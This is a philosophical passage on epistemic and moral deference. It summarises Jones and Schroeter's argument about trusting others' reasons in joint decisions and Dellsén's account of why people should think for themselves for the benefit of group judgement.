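Someone who has heard an authority's reasons may still need to defer. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, describe a union member who learns from others that solidarity with her colleagues is a reason to strike now. She knows the reason but can't see why it outweighs the reasons against striking. The philosopher Tobias Steinig objects that people who give reasons are arguing or teaching, so the listener isn't taking their word for anything. Jones and Schroeter reply that the union member still relies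 on the authority of the people who told her, because she can't see for herself how the reason supports the conclusion. If the circumstances changed slightly, she would have to ask those people again.

Jones and Schroeter think Hills and Steinig overlook that people often have to make moral decisions together. An administrator who knows little about disability may have to sit on a committee on disability policy. The committee can't simply exclude everyone who lacks moral expertise, because people who had no say may not support the decision. Jones and Schroeter conclude that the administrator can take a full part in the decision while trusting other members about some of the reasons for it.

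In Jones and Schroeter's main example, a committee appointing a philosopher has agreed to look for philosophical excellence. The philosophers on it can't persuade the Dean, who comes from another field, that their candidate is the best. He judges research by the standards of his own field and threatens to block the appointment because he can't in good conscience approve a judgement he doesn't share. Jones and Schroeter think he should trust the philosophers' judgement and support their candidate. They describe his mistake as the attitude "convince me, or you must be wrong".

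The philosophers may be favouring a friend, and part of the Dean's job may be to stop them. He could ask philosophers at other universities to assess the candidates' work without telling them whom the department prefers. If they chose the same candidate, he would have little excuse for blocking the appointment. He is entitled to hear the department's reasons and check for bias, but not to delay the appointment until he can judge philosophy as well as its philosophers can.

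Jones and Schroeter say that people often overlook such limits because they expect moral competence in one area to carry over to others. Someone who thinks well about justice in politics may be blind to injustice in families. Social position makes this worse, because powerful people tend to trust their own judgement too much and less powerful people too little. If a committee accepts only reasons everyone finds convincing, its most self-assured members can block reasons that others are right to take seriously. In such cases, the person with less power may be the better judge, and the more powerful person should defer.

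### Thinking for oneself when others know better

Dellsén's *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* asks why people should make up their own minds about questions that others can answer at least as well. On almost any public question, a person could find someone at least as likely as she is to be right, yet people admire independent thinking and universities try to teach it.

According to Dellsén, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that thinking critically about such questions can be irresponsible because it is less reliable than other methods, including asking experts. Grundmann similarly argues that a layperson who disagrees with an expert has probably made a mistake. Dellsén objects that Huemer's view doesn't explain why people evolved to think for themselves and admire others who do. That objection is weak, since people could have acquired the habit when they had nobody reliable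 to ask.

Huemer's argument is much stronger against settling a question alone than against talking to experts. A patient who asks her surgeon for his reasons is using his knowledge, and she can still adopt his conclusion. *An Interpersonal-Epistemic Account of Intellectual Autonomy* (Sato, 2018) likewise bases intellectual autonomy on questioning between people instead of self-reliance. Zagzebski goes further, arguing that even the teaching authority of the Catholic Church can be compatible with autonomy. If either is right, the patient doesn't give up her autonomy just by taking the surgeon's word.

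The most popular reason for thinking for oneself is that nobody else can understand something for you. Dellsén accepts that a person has to see for herself how the parts of an explanation are connected, but he denies that she also has to judge whether they are true. In his example, someone learns from a teacher how the number of people each COVID-19 patient infects depends on how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered. She can follow the derivation and see how the parts are connected while believing everything the teacher tells her. On this view, the value of understanding is a reason to ask for an explanation but not to doubt it.

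Another argument comes from John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. If people think for themselves, they will disagree more, and disagreement makes them look for more evidence and examine their assumptions. In the long run, this should bring each of them closer to the truth. Dellsén doesn't think this solves the puzzle either, partly because a person can benefit from others' disagreements without contributing an opinion of her own.

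His own answer is that people should think for themselves for the benefit of others. Suppose ten surgeons are each right about a treatment 70% of the time, an eleventh is right 80% of the time, and they all err independently. Each of the ten could become more accurate by adopting the eleventh's opinion. But if all ten did so, a patient who followed the majority would be right only 80% of the time, compared with about 93% if all eleven judged for themselves.

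This argument applies only to people whom others might consult. The patient doesn't improve any consensus by forming her own opinion about cartilage, so the argument gives her no reason not to defer. It does apply to a juror or a member of an ethics committee, because the group's decision depends partly on what each member thinks. A juror who always votes with the most impressive member may well improve his own accuracy, but he makes the jury's agreement worth less.

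Even the surgeons don't have to keep their own opinions. Each could record his judgement before hearing from the others, then adopt the majority's view and treat his patients accordingly. He would also be right about 93% of the time. But when a patient or colleague asks for his independent opinion, he should report the judgement he recorded, because otherwise they may count his agreement with the majority as another independent vote for its view.
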